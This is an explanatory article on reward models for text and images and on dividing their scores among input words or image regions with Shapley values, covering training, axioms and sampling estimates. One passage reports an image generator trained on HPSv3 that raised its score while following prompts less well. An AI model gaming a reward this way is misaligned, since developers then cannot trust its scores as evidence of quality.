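# Attributing a reward model's score to words and image regions

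## Reward models and what it means to attribute a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated picture, and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on people's choices between outputs, so that it gives higher scores to the kinds of output people tend to choose. They then use the score in place of a person's judgment to rank outputs, compare generators or train new ones.

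A reward model's score does not show which parts of the input produced it. A long answer may score well because of one correct sentence or a polite opening, and a picture may score well because of a sharp face, despite a botched background. Attribution methods divide the score among the input words or image regions. The most common rule for dividing it is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The meaning of each share depends on how the reward model computes the score.

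### Training from comparisons

The usual training data are pairwise comparisons: an annotator sees one prompt with two outputs and picks the better output. To get from a pile of such choices to a score for each output, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in a few steps. Give every output a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and suppose that a judge picks output 1 over output 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). An output three times as strong as its rival then wins three times in four. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, so that scores can take any value, and divide top and bottom by e^(r₁):

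P(output 1 beats output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent.

During training, the network scores both outputs of a pair, and the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen output scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Each training step adjusts the network to lower this loss, which pushes the scores of chosen outputs above those of rejected ones.

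Under this formula, differences in score are measured in log odds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to summaries of Reddit posts, describes the reward model's task as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one. If one answer scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than another, the predicted odds that it is better are therefore two to one. Each word's share of the score is in the same unit, so a word with a share of +0.69 doubles the odds in favor of its answer.

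Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so the formula does not fix a zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shifts all scores so that the answers the annotators wrote themselves average 0, but another convention would work as well. A score of 1.4 is therefore meaningful only relative to a reference point, and so is any division of it into shares. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt and any bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the loss. This complicates methods that assign shares of the score to the words of the prompt.

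The human choices used to train reward models are also noisy. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. When the developers trained reward models on four groups of annotators and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy. An attribution explains the score the model returned, including any error in it.

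### How a language reward model reads its score

To build a reward model for text, developers usually start from a trained language model. They remove the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, and put a linear layer with a single output in its place. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token the network computes a long vector called the hidden state. In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at a token depends on that token and on everything before it. Only the last token's hidden state depends on the whole text, so the linear layer reads the score from there:

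score = w · h_last + b

where h_last is the hidden state at the last real token, typically an end-of-text marker, and w and b are learned numbers.

An early word affects the score only by changing the last hidden state, and its influence mixes with that of all the other words along the way. The network therefore doesn't store a separate contribution for each word. Some related models do return numbers for parts of a response. An outcome reward model estimates at each token the probability that the final answer will be correct, and a process reward model grades each step of a chain of reasoning. But these numbers are separate predictions that do not add up to a score, so they are not an attribution of one.

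### Four image reward models

Reward models for images use the same comparisons and nearly the same loss. They differ in where the prompt and the picture meet.

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP, a network with one encoder for text and one for images, trained to place matching captions and pictures close together in a shared vector space. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) built PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on 583,747 choices from users of a web app, who wrote their own prompts and could declare a tie. The score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, times a learned constant. For HPSv2, *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) collected 798,090 choices from hired annotators, retrained the upper layers of both encoders, and reported the score as the inner product times 100. In both models, the encoders process the prompt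 and the image separately, so the two are combined only in the inner product.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines the image and the text earlier. It starts from BLIP, another network for images and text, which uses cross-attention, so the representation of each word draws on the features of the picture while the network is still processing the text. A small output network then turns the combined features into one number. For the training data, annotators ranked between four and nine images per prompt, which gave 136,892 pairs. The model overfit quickly, and freezing 70 percent of its layers gave the best accuracy.

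*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) is much larger. It starts from Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model of about seven billion parameters that processes image and text together. Later papers, including *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), name the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base. The HPSv3 dataset holds 1.17 million comparisons and includes real photographs. The model outputs a mean and a spread, which describe a bell curve, instead of a single number. The mean is the natural choice for the score. In training, the probability that one image beats another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both images' bell curves, which softens the penalty on pairs that annotators found hard to judge.

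Reward models score images on different scales. In the developers' benchmarks, average scores for image generators ranged from about 23 to 28 on HPSv2, from −1.24 to 0.26 on ImageReward, and from −0.24 to 10.55 on HPSv3. Half a point attributed to an image region is therefore a large contribution to an ImageReward score but a very small one to an HPSv3 score.

### What developers do with the scores

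The simplest use of a reward model is ranking, where developers generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. In a test by Kirstain and colleagues, people preferred the images selected with PickScore to those selected with plain CLIP 71.3 percent of the time. Developers also use the scores to filter whole datasets before fine-tuning a generator on them. To evaluate a generator, they average the scores of many of its outputs. Wu and colleagues score each generator on 3,200 prompts in four styles, and Ma and colleagues use 12,000 prompts.

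Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a generator on the score, adjusts it to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. Xu and colleagues use a more direct method for image generators that start from noise and remove it over about forty steps. They compute how the score would change with each of the generator's parameters, working backward through one randomly chosen late step, and adjust the parameters to raise the score.

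Training is also the main reason why people want attributions. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone. Over 1,000 steps, the HPSv3 score rose by 33 percent, while the score on a separate checklist of whether the pictures contained what the prompts asked for fell by roughly 14 percent. The generator had learned to produce something that raised the score but that the prompts did not request. If a developer could see before training that glossy backgrounds, for example, receive large shares of the score, they could reasonably guess that a generator trained on the score will produce more of them. People also want attributions in order to assign credit to individual tokens. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the reward for a generated text typically arrives only at its final position, so an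 answer of 300 tokens yields one number for 300 choices. Shares for single tokens would give the training algorithm more information, and some researchers train generators on such shares.

### Units, masking and the quantity to divide

A reward model might score the answer "Great question! Boil it for eight minutes." to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" A *unit* is a part of the input that an attribution method keeps or removes as a whole. Units can be tokens, phrases or sentences; in this example they are the answer's two sentences. The *value function* v(S) is the score when only the units in the set S remain. With two units, there are four possible sets. The scores below are invented for illustration.

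| Units kept | Score v(S) |
| --- | --- |
| neither | −1.0 |
| "Great question!" | −0.6 |
| "Boil it for eight minutes." | 1.2 |
| both | 2.0 |

The first row is the *empty-input score*. It is not zero, and since the zero of the scale is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect that it would be. What an attribution divides is the distance from the bottom row to the top one:

sum of all shares = v(all units) − v(no units) = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0

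Adding a constant to every score does not change this difference, so it doesn't matter that the scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of 3.0 is the log odds that a judge would pick the full answer over the empty one, or odds of about 20 to 1. But annotators do not normally compare full answers with empty ones. Blank and half-blank answers are *off-distribution inputs*, unlike anything in the training data, so their scores are extrapolations.

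The greeting's share of the 3.0 depends on how we measure it. Removing the greeting from the full answer lowers the score by 0.8, which is its *leave-one-out effect*, but adding it to the empty answer raises the score by only 0.4. For the instruction, the same two calculations give 2.6 and 2.2. The leave-one-out effects sum to 3.4, and the effects of adding each sentence alone sum to 2.6. Neither total equals 3.0 because of an *interaction*, meaning that the two sentences add 0.4 more together than they do separately. Any attribution method needs a rule for allocating this 0.4. The Shapley value averages each unit's effect over the orders in which units can be added, which here splits the 0.4 evenly and gives the greeting 0.6 and the instruction 2.4.

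These figures also depend on *masking*, the rule for what replaces a removed unit. The table uses deletion. If mask tokens replaced the greeting instead, the network would receive a different text, so the 1.2 in the third row would probably change, and both shares would change with it.

The same definitions apply to pictures. Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle against a brick wall" and the picture shows a bicycle, a wall and a strip of pavement. The units could be these three objects or the squares of a grid. If masking means blurring, the value of the bicycle alone is the score of the prompt paired with the picture when everything except the bicycle is blurred. The empty-input score is the score when the whole picture is blurred. Blurring preserves the broad colors, including the red, but a flat gray fill removes them. The two masking rules will therefore generally give different empty-input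 scores, and so different totals to divide among the units. Both examples hold the prompt fixed, but a method could also treat the prompt's words as units.

### Which part, which property, and how good a judge

An attribution shows which part of the input moved the score, but not which property of that part was responsible. "Great question!" may have received its 0.6 because the network responds to politeness, to the exclamation mark or to a longer answer. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing the scores of variants, such as a greeting without the exclamation mark or a neutral opening of the same length. Similarly, a large share for the bicycle could be due to its color, its sharp rendering or its match with a word in the prompt.

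Whether the score measures quality well is a separate question, and answering it takes evidence from outside the reward model. Su and colleagues gave reward models a picture with two captions, one of which put an object in the wrong place. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored the right caption higher between 50 and 52 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. An attribution of such a score can still be accurate. If a greeting raises the score even though no reader cares about it, a correct attribution assigns the greeting a positive share.

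## The Shapley value of a reward score

Two units, as in the egg-boiling answer, can be added in only two orders, and averaging over both splits the interaction evenly. The Shapley value extends this averaging to any number of units. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to value a player's position in a game where players gain by cooperating. Hart's survey of the field, *Advances in Value Theory* (1990), describes it as an advance estimate of what a player can expect to earn. Such a game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives the worth of every possible group of them. For a reward model, the players are the units, and v is the value function.

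### The formula

Let N be the set of all n units. The Shapley value of unit i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when unit i joins S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the units in S come before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the units before it and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The formula therefore amounts to going through every order, adding the units one at a time, recording how much the score changes when unit i arrives, and taking the average.

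"Order" here means the order in which words are added, not their order in the sentence. A word added late still goes in its original position.

The weights for each set size add up to 1/n. In a twenty-word answer, the effect of adding a word to the blank answer gets a twentieth of the weight, and the word's leave-one-out effect gets another twentieth. The other 90 percent goes to score changes between two partly blank answers, and annotators don't normally judge partly blank answers.

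### A three-word example

Suppose the prompt is "Was the guidebook any good?" and the answer is "not very helpful". The scores below are invented, and removing a word means deleting it.

| Words kept | Score |
| --- | --- |
| none | −1.0 |
| not | −1.2 |
| very | −0.8 |
| helpful | 0.8 |
| not very | −1.2 |
| not helpful | −0.6 |
| very helpful | 1.4 |
| not very helpful | −0.4 |

Three words can be added in six orders. Each row of the next table shows one order and the change in the score when each word is added.

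| Order of adding | not | very | helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, very, helpful | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| not, helpful, very | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| very, not, helpful | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| very, helpful, not | −1.8 | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| helpful, not, very | −1.4 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| helpful, very, not | −1.8 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| **Average** | **−0.97** | **+0.23** | **+1.33** |

Every row adds up to 0.6, the full score minus the empty-input score, so the averages do too. The leave-one-out effects are −1.8, +0.2 and +0.8, which add up to −0.8. That sum has the wrong sign, because the full answer scores higher than the blank one.

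The word "helpful" gets the largest positive share, even though the answer calls the book unhelpful, because most of that share comes from sets without "not". Adding "helpful" to those sets raises the score by 1.8 or 2.2, but adding it to sets with "not" raises the score by only 0.6 or 0.8. Deleting "helpful" from this answer would lower the score by 0.8, rather than by its share of 1.33.

### What the axioms mean for a score

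Game theorists justify the Shapley value by showing that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms. These axioms were originally conditions for a fair payment. A reward score isn't a payment to the words of an answer, so each axiom needs its own interpretation for scores.

*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the total. Hart follows the usual convention that a group with no members is worth nothing, so his total is v(N). For a reward model, the total is v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The shares add up to exactly this total because, in every order, the changes sum to the full score minus the empty-input score.

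*Symmetry* requires equal shares for two units that have the same effect on the score when added to any set containing neither of them. Suppose two sentences in an answer both give the correct temperature, and the score is −1 with neither sentence and 1 with either or both. Both leave-one-out effects are zero because each sentence makes the other redundant. The Shapley value gives each sentence half of the 2-point increase. Two synonyms can get different shares because the axiom compares their effects on the network's score, not their meanings.

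*Null player* requires that a unit get a share of zero if it never changes the score, whatever else is present. Exact zeros are probably rare in a neural network, because deleting even an empty phrase shifts the position of every later word. A very small share may therefore be due to this shift.

*Linearity* means that if a developer adds the scores of a helpfulness model and a safety model, each word's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares of the two scores. The same holds for weighted sums and averages of several reward models' scores. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses this property for language models. It computes how much each token of a source text contributed to each token of a response, then adds these values to get the source token's contribution to the whole response.

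*TokenShapley* also adds up the values of several source tokens to get a value for a sentence, but linearity does not justify that step. The shares of the words in a phrase generally do not add up to the share the phrase would get as a single unit. In the guidebook answer, the shares of "not" and "very" add up to −0.73, while "not very" as one unit would get −0.70. The gap is small here, but it grows with the interactions between words inside the phrase and words outside it.

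Linearity also does not extend to other functions of the score, such as probabilities, so results for scores and for probabilities are not interchangeable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the full answer has a 65 percent chance of beating the blank one, 15 percentage points above even odds. Dividing those 15 points with the same formula gives "not" −17, "very" +4 and "helpful" +27. On the probability scale, "not" offsets 62 percent of the share of "helpful", compared with 73 percent on the score scale.

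Splitting the scores into pieces shows why the four axioms allow only one attribution. Alone, "not" adds −0.2 to the empty-input score of −1.0, "very" adds +0.2, and "helpful" adds +1.8. For "not helpful", the relevant pieces sum to −1.0 − 0.2 + 1.8 = 0.6, but the actual score is −0.6, so the interaction of the two words is −1.2. Subtracting the smaller pieces in the same way gives −0.2 for "not" with "very", +0.4 for "very" with "helpful", and −0.2 for all three words together.

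Each piece is a small game, worth its amount if all its words are present and nothing otherwise. The null player axiom gives zero to words outside the piece, and symmetry and efficiency together split the amount equally among the words inside it. By linearity, a word's Shapley value is the sum of its shares across all the pieces. For "not", the sum is −0.2 + (−0.2)/2 + (−1.2)/2 + (−0.2)/3 ≈ −0.97.

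The Shapley value splits the −1.2 interaction equally between "not" and "helpful". Deleting either word removes the interaction, so the eight scores don't show which word modifies the other. A linguist might assign the whole −1.2 to "not" because it negates "helpful", which would give "not" −1.57 and "helpful" +1.93. An attribution that used grammar in this way would not satisfy symmetry.

### From games to models

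Lundberg and Lee (2017) published the best-known application of the Shapley value to model explanation in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, although they credit three earlier methods with the same idea. One of these, Shapley regression values, retrained the model on every subset of the input features. This is infeasible for a reward model with billions of parameters, so attribution methods mask units in the input instead of retraining the network.

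Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model in its own right:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_n z_n

where z_i is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is absent. They show that six existing methods have this form. Besides the three based on the Shapley value, these are LIME, which fits the sum by regression, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace a prediction back through the layers of a network.

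Lundberg and Lee then prove that the Shapley value is the only choice of the φ_i that meets three conditions. *Local accuracy* is efficiency with the starting point included, so φ₀ and the shares must add up to the model's output. *Missingness* requires a share of zero for any unit absent from the original input. *Consistency* requires that if a unit's effect on every set is at least as large in one model as in another, its share is at least as large too. For example, if "very" raises a reward model's score by at least as much after retraining as before in every context, its share cannot have fallen.

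The proof builds on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist H. Peyton Young. Hart reports that a single requirement can replace the linearity and null player axioms, namely that a player's value depends only on the changes the player makes by joining groups. This is important for reward scores because their differences are more meaningful than their levels.

The starting point φ₀ is the model's output for the empty input, with every feature removed. This can mean the output for a blank input. In SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version, removing a feature means averaging the model's output over the values the feature might have taken, so φ₀ is the model's average output.

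### The undetermined constant

The Bradley-Terry loss implies that comparisons don't distinguish a reward model that returns r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x from one that returns r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Rankings of several answers don't distinguish them either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this by showing that a factor of e^c(x) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the standard formula for the probability of a ranking.

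More data of the same kind does not determine the constant. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that a reward function can reproduce the true preference probabilities exactly and still differ from the true reward by a shift for each prompt. Shifting all scores by the same amount, as the InstructGPT developers did, removes one overall constant but not the differences in shift between prompts. A trained network's scores do have a definite level for each prompt, but that level depends on the network's starting weights and the details of training, and the annotators' choices do not determine it.

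The constant doesn't change the shares of an answer's words as long as the prompt stays fixed and the empty-input score comes from the model. In the guidebook example, adding 4 to every score, including the blank answer's, leaves every change in the table of orders the same, so the shares are still −0.97, +0.23 and +1.33.

The constant no longer cancels if the empty-input score is defined as 0. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training language models on Shapley values of the reward, takes this definition from game theory. For every other set of units S, v(S) is the reward model's score. In the example, this changes only the first step of each order, which now starts from 0 instead of −1.0. Each word comes first in a third of the orders, so each share falls by 1/3.

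| Word | Empty-input score measured (−1.0) | Set to 0 | Set to 0, after adding 4 to all real scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −0.97 | −1.30 | +0.03 |
| very | +0.23 | −0.10 | +1.23 |
| helpful | +1.33 | +1.00 | +2.33 |
| **Total** | **0.60** | **−0.40** | **3.60** |

In the second column of numbers, "very" has a negative share, although adding it lowers no set's score in the example. When "very" comes first, its share includes the low score that a nearly empty answer gets anyway. The last column is for a reward model that matches the first on every human comparison, and there even "not" has a positive share.

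Setting the empty-input score to 0 adds v(∅)/n to every share. This preserves the order of the words within an answer but can change the signs of their shares. It also distorts comparisons between answers of different lengths, because a short answer spreads v(∅) over fewer words. The distortion can be severe on scales far from zero, such as HPSv2's. As an invented example, suppose a picture scores 27 and its fully blurred version scores 20, so the picture's content accounts for 7 points. If the picture is cut into 49 patches, setting the empty-input score to 0 adds 0.41 to each patch's share, almost three times the average real share of 0.14.

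Cao and colleagues want the shares to add up to the full score because their proof that the new training signal leaves the best generator unchanged relies on it. Subtracting the measured score of a blank answer could probably work too, because *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that adding a function of the prompt alone to the reward does not change which generator is optimal. This result applies if the blank answer's score depends only on the prompt, but Cao and colleagues replace removed units with blank spaces, so the score may also depend on the blank answer's length.

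Their implementation may differ from their definition. They compute the shares with the SHAP software package that accompanies Lundberg and Lee's paper. In that paper, φ₀ is the measured output for the empty input.

In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep φ₀ explicit, but c(x) still affects the result through a later step. They pass the token shares through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiply the weights by the full score. Adding a constant to all the shares doesn't change the weights, so the choice of empty-input score has no effect on them. The full score, however, still contains c(x). In the guidebook example, the weights are 0.07 for "not", 0.23 for "very" and 0.70 for "helpful". Multiplying them by the full score of −0.4 gives "helpful" the largest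 penalty, −0.28, and "not" the smallest, −0.03. If 4 is added to every score, "helpful" instead gets the largest bonus, +2.51.

The reference can also be something other than a blank answer. Cao and colleagues mention, but do not compute, an ideal v(S) that keeps the units in S, has the generator write the rest many times, and averages the scores. When S is empty, this is the average score of the generator's answers to the prompt, so the shares add up to the answer's score minus that average. Because all these answers share one prompt, c(x) cancels here too, but it would not cancel if the average were taken over answers to other prompts.

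### Shares for the words of the prompt

If a method also treats the prompt's words as units, removing one of them changes the prompt. The constant then changes from c of the full prompt to c of the shortened prompt, so measuring the empty-input score no longer helps.

If the whole prompt is treated as a single unit and the answer is held fixed, the prompt's share is the answer's score with the prompt minus its score with a blank prompt. Suppose "very helpful" scores 1.4 with the guidebook question and 0.9 with a blank prompt, so the prompt's share is +0.5. "Not very helpful" scores −0.4 with the question and 0.1 without it, so the prompt's share is −0.5. If a second reward model adds 3 points to every answer to this question and nothing to answers to a blank prompt, the shares become +3.5 and +2.5, but both models still predict the same human choices between answers to the same prompt. Comparisons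 between answers to one prompt therefore cannot show whether the question counted for or against "not very helpful".

The second model's score is the first model's score plus c. By linearity, each unit's share therefore changes by its Shapley value in a game where the score is c alone. The answer's words do not affect c, so they are null players in that game, and only the shares of the prompt's words change.

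The explanation used by Koo and colleagues covers prompt and completion together, so the values it assigns to prompt tokens include this arbitrary part. Something similar would happen if one applied the method in *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) to an image reward model. *MM-SHAP* studies image-text matching models. It puts the words of a caption and the patches of an image into one game, and takes the output with everything masked as the empty-input score. For a reward model trained only on choices between images for the same prompt, the comparisons would leave part of the caption words' shares undetermined, but this would not affect the image patches' shares. The caption words' shares would still describe the network correctly, but they could not serve as evidence of what annotators responded to.

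### Dividing the difference between two answers

Comparisons determine the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so an attribution can divide that difference instead of a single score.

Because the Shapley value is linear, a word's share of the difference between two scores is its share in the first answer minus its share in the second. For example, "very helpful" scores 1.4 and "not very helpful" scores −0.4. The difference of 1.8 corresponds to odds of about six to one in favor of the shorter answer. In that answer, the table of scores above shows that "very" adds 0.2 or 0.6 and "helpful" adds 1.8 or 2.2, depending on the order in which the words are added.

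| Word | Share in "very helpful" | Share in "not very helpful" | Share of the lead | Share of the lead if empty = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| helpful | +2.00 | +1.33 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| very | +0.40 | +0.23 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| not | absent | −0.97 | +0.97 | +1.30 |
| **Total** | **2.40** | **0.60** | **1.80** | **1.80** |

With deletion, both answers have the same empty version, so the empty-input score cancels from the total and the shares add up to the lead. The total now compares two real answers, as the annotators did. If each removed word were instead replaced with a blank, the two empty versions would have different lengths and might have different scores, and the shares would add up to the lead minus the difference between those scores. In the last column, setting the empty-input score to 0 still gives the right total but distorts the shares of individual words, because the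 error is spread over two words in one answer and three in the other.

Dividing the score difference also removes the constant c(x) from the prompt's share. In both reward models of the previous example, "very helpful" leads by 1.8 points with the guidebook question and by 0.8 without it, so the prompt adds 1.0 to the lead in either model. For prompt words, this is a strong reason to divide differences rather than single scores, although the score with a blank prompt is still an extrapolation.

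The division among the answer's words is less settled. The two answers differ only in the word "not", and deleting it accounts for the whole 1.8-point lead. Yet "not" gets only 0.97 points, and "very" and "helpful", which appear in both answers, get the rest. This is because "not" weakens the effect of these words, and the Shapley value shares that interaction among all the words involved. To measure the effect of the edit, one should keep the shared words fixed and treat "not" as the only unit, which gives it the full 1.8 points.

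The same idea works for larger edits. One answer becomes the reference, and removing a unit means replacing it with what the reference has in that place. The empty-input score is then the reference answer's score, and the shares add up by construction to the difference between the two answers' scores. DeepLIFT similarly uses a reference input that the user chooses. Using a reference answer suits two versions of a sentence or two pictures with the same layout. The words of two independently written answers have no natural pairing, and a text that mixes the two may be as unlike the training data as a text full of blanks.

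## The cost of exact computation and estimates by sampling

Dividing the score of "not very helpful" exactly among its three words took eight scores, because each word is either kept or removed. With n units, the reward model must score all 2^n sets of kept units, because every set's score enters every unit's share. Its weight is positive if the set contains the unit and negative if it does not. The same 2^n scores are used for all the units.

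| Units | Sets to score | Time at 1,000 scores a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 40 | about 10^12 | 35 years |
| 196 | about 10^59 | about 10^48 years |

The last row is a picture cut into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Choosing larger units is the simplest way to reduce the computation, since an answer split into ten sentences takes about a second. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses whole objects instead of pixels for this reason. The drawback is that a sentence's share does not show which of its words raised the score.

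### What the hardness results cover

An algorithm that uses the network's weights as well as its scores might avoid filling in the whole table. Such shortcuts exist for simple models. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove that exact values are quick to compute for linear regression and decision trees if the input features are statistically independent. They also prove that, under the same assumption, the problem is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and computer scientists do not expect any #P-hard problem to have a fast algorithm.

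The efficiency axiom links computing the shares to counting. These proofs remove features by averaging, as SHAP does, so the shares add up to the output for this input minus the average output over all inputs. If a network outputs only 0 or 1, that average is the fraction of inputs for which it outputs 1. Anyone who could compute the shares quickly could subtract their sum from the output for this input to get the average, then multiply by the number of possible inputs to count those that produce a 1. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this argument to prove that computing the shares is #P-hard for binarized networks with a single hidden layer.

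The argument does not apply when removed units are replaced with a fixed blank, because the shares then add up to the difference between two of the reward model's scores, which takes only two runs to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, cover this case and find that exact computation is still hard for several types of neural network. For recurrent networks, for example, they prove that it is coNP-hard, which also makes a fast exact algorithm very unlikely.

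All of these are worst-case results. They make it very unlikely that one fast method computes exact values for every network of a given type, but a particular trained reward model could still have a structure that makes exact computation fast. They also don't rule out good estimates.

### Sampling orders

The most direct estimate follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders, but uses a random sample of the orders:

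1. Draw a random order of the units.
2. Score the empty input, then add the units one at a time in that order, scoring the input after each addition. This takes n + 1 scores.
3. Record the change in the score when each unit arrives.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each unit's recorded changes.

The empty and full inputs are the same in every order, so each further order requires only n − 1 new scores. The estimated shares add up to the right total even after one order. The estimate is also unbiased, or right on average, because each recorded change is drawn at random from the list of changes whose mean is the Shapley value.

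The sampling estimate's typical error after m orders is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the unit's change across orders, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many orders. In the guidebook example, s is 0.72 for "not" and 0.18 for "very", because "not" interacts strongly with "helpful". A unit with the same effect in every set would need only one order.

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) showed how to turn this into a guarantee when the range of the changes is known. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which divides a model's performance among its training examples, contains a version that is easy to apply to units. All n estimates are within ε of the exact shares with probability at least 1 − δ if

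m ≥ (2r² / ε²) × ln(2n / δ)

where r is the range of the scores. Suppose that the scores of all the partly blank versions of an answer lie within 3 points of one another, and that we want every share to within 0.1 with 95 percent probability. For 20 words, the formula asks for about 12,000 orders, or 230,000 scores, which is only a modest saving on the full million. For 40 words, it asks for about 520,000 scores, which takes nine minutes instead of 35 years.

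These figures are pessimistic because they are based on the widest spread the range permits. If the effect of a word in a 40-word answer varied as much as that of "not", about 200 orders, or 8,000 scores, would bring its margin of error down to 0.1. The range of a reward model's scores is also rarely known in advance, so in practice it makes more sense to estimate the error from the spread of the recorded changes. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) uses sampled orders to explain the outputs of language models, and cuts the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes, largely by making each run of the model faster.

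### An order and its reverse

A simple way to improve the estimate is to follow each sampled order with its reverse and average the two. In the guidebook example, the order "not, very, helpful" gives changes of −0.2, 0.0 and +0.8, which are poor estimates. The reverse order gives −1.8 for "not", +0.6 for "very" and +1.8 for "helpful". The averages are −1.0, +0.3 and +1.3, close to the exact shares of −0.97, +0.23 and +1.33.

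This works because an interaction between two words affects the score when the later one is added. That word is "not" in one order and "helpful" in the reverse order, so each gets half of their interaction, as in the Shapley value. The only error comes from the three-word interaction of −0.2, which the two orders split between "not" and "helpful" instead of among all three words.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally why pairing helps. It splits the value function into an even part, which is the average of the scores of a set and its complement (all the other units), and an odd part, which is half the difference between them. Adding a unit in one order and then in the reverse order changes the even part by equal and opposite amounts, so the even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Scoring sets together with their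 complements removes the even part from the estimate. Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because it leaves half as many independent samples, but it gave lower errors on every dataset in the paper's comparison.

### KernelSHAP and LIME

Sampling orders uses each score for only one or two units. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as SHAP, uses each score to estimate all the shares together. It fits the additive model g from the previous section to the scores of masked inputs by weighted regression, choosing the φ_i that minimize

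Σ_S w(S) × [v(S) − φ₀ − Σ_{i in S} φ_i]²

with

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so the fit must match those two scores exactly. If the sum covers all other sets, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

For three words, the six sets between the empty set and the full set all have weight 1/3, and the regression returns the exact Shapley values. Even so, adding up these shares can predict the score of a shortened answer poorly. The fitted sum for "very helpful" is 0.57, while the model's score is 1.4.

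In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of sets. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes one version, which draws a set size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), draws a random set of that size, and repeats this 20,000 times before solving the regression. With 20 words, about 30 percent of the draws keep or remove a single word, and only 3 percent keep exactly ten.

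The sampled regression approaches the exact values as the sample grows, but for a finite sample it is harder to analyze than an average over orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that it has some bias as well as variance. Marzouk and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as lacking formal guarantees, although the theory has since advanced. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP, from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), changes how often the regression samples each set and has a proof that a nearly linear number of scores is enough. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sufficient sample sizes for bounded scores, which grow as n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP. The constants are unspecified, so a developer can't use these rates to calculate how many scores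 a given answer needs.

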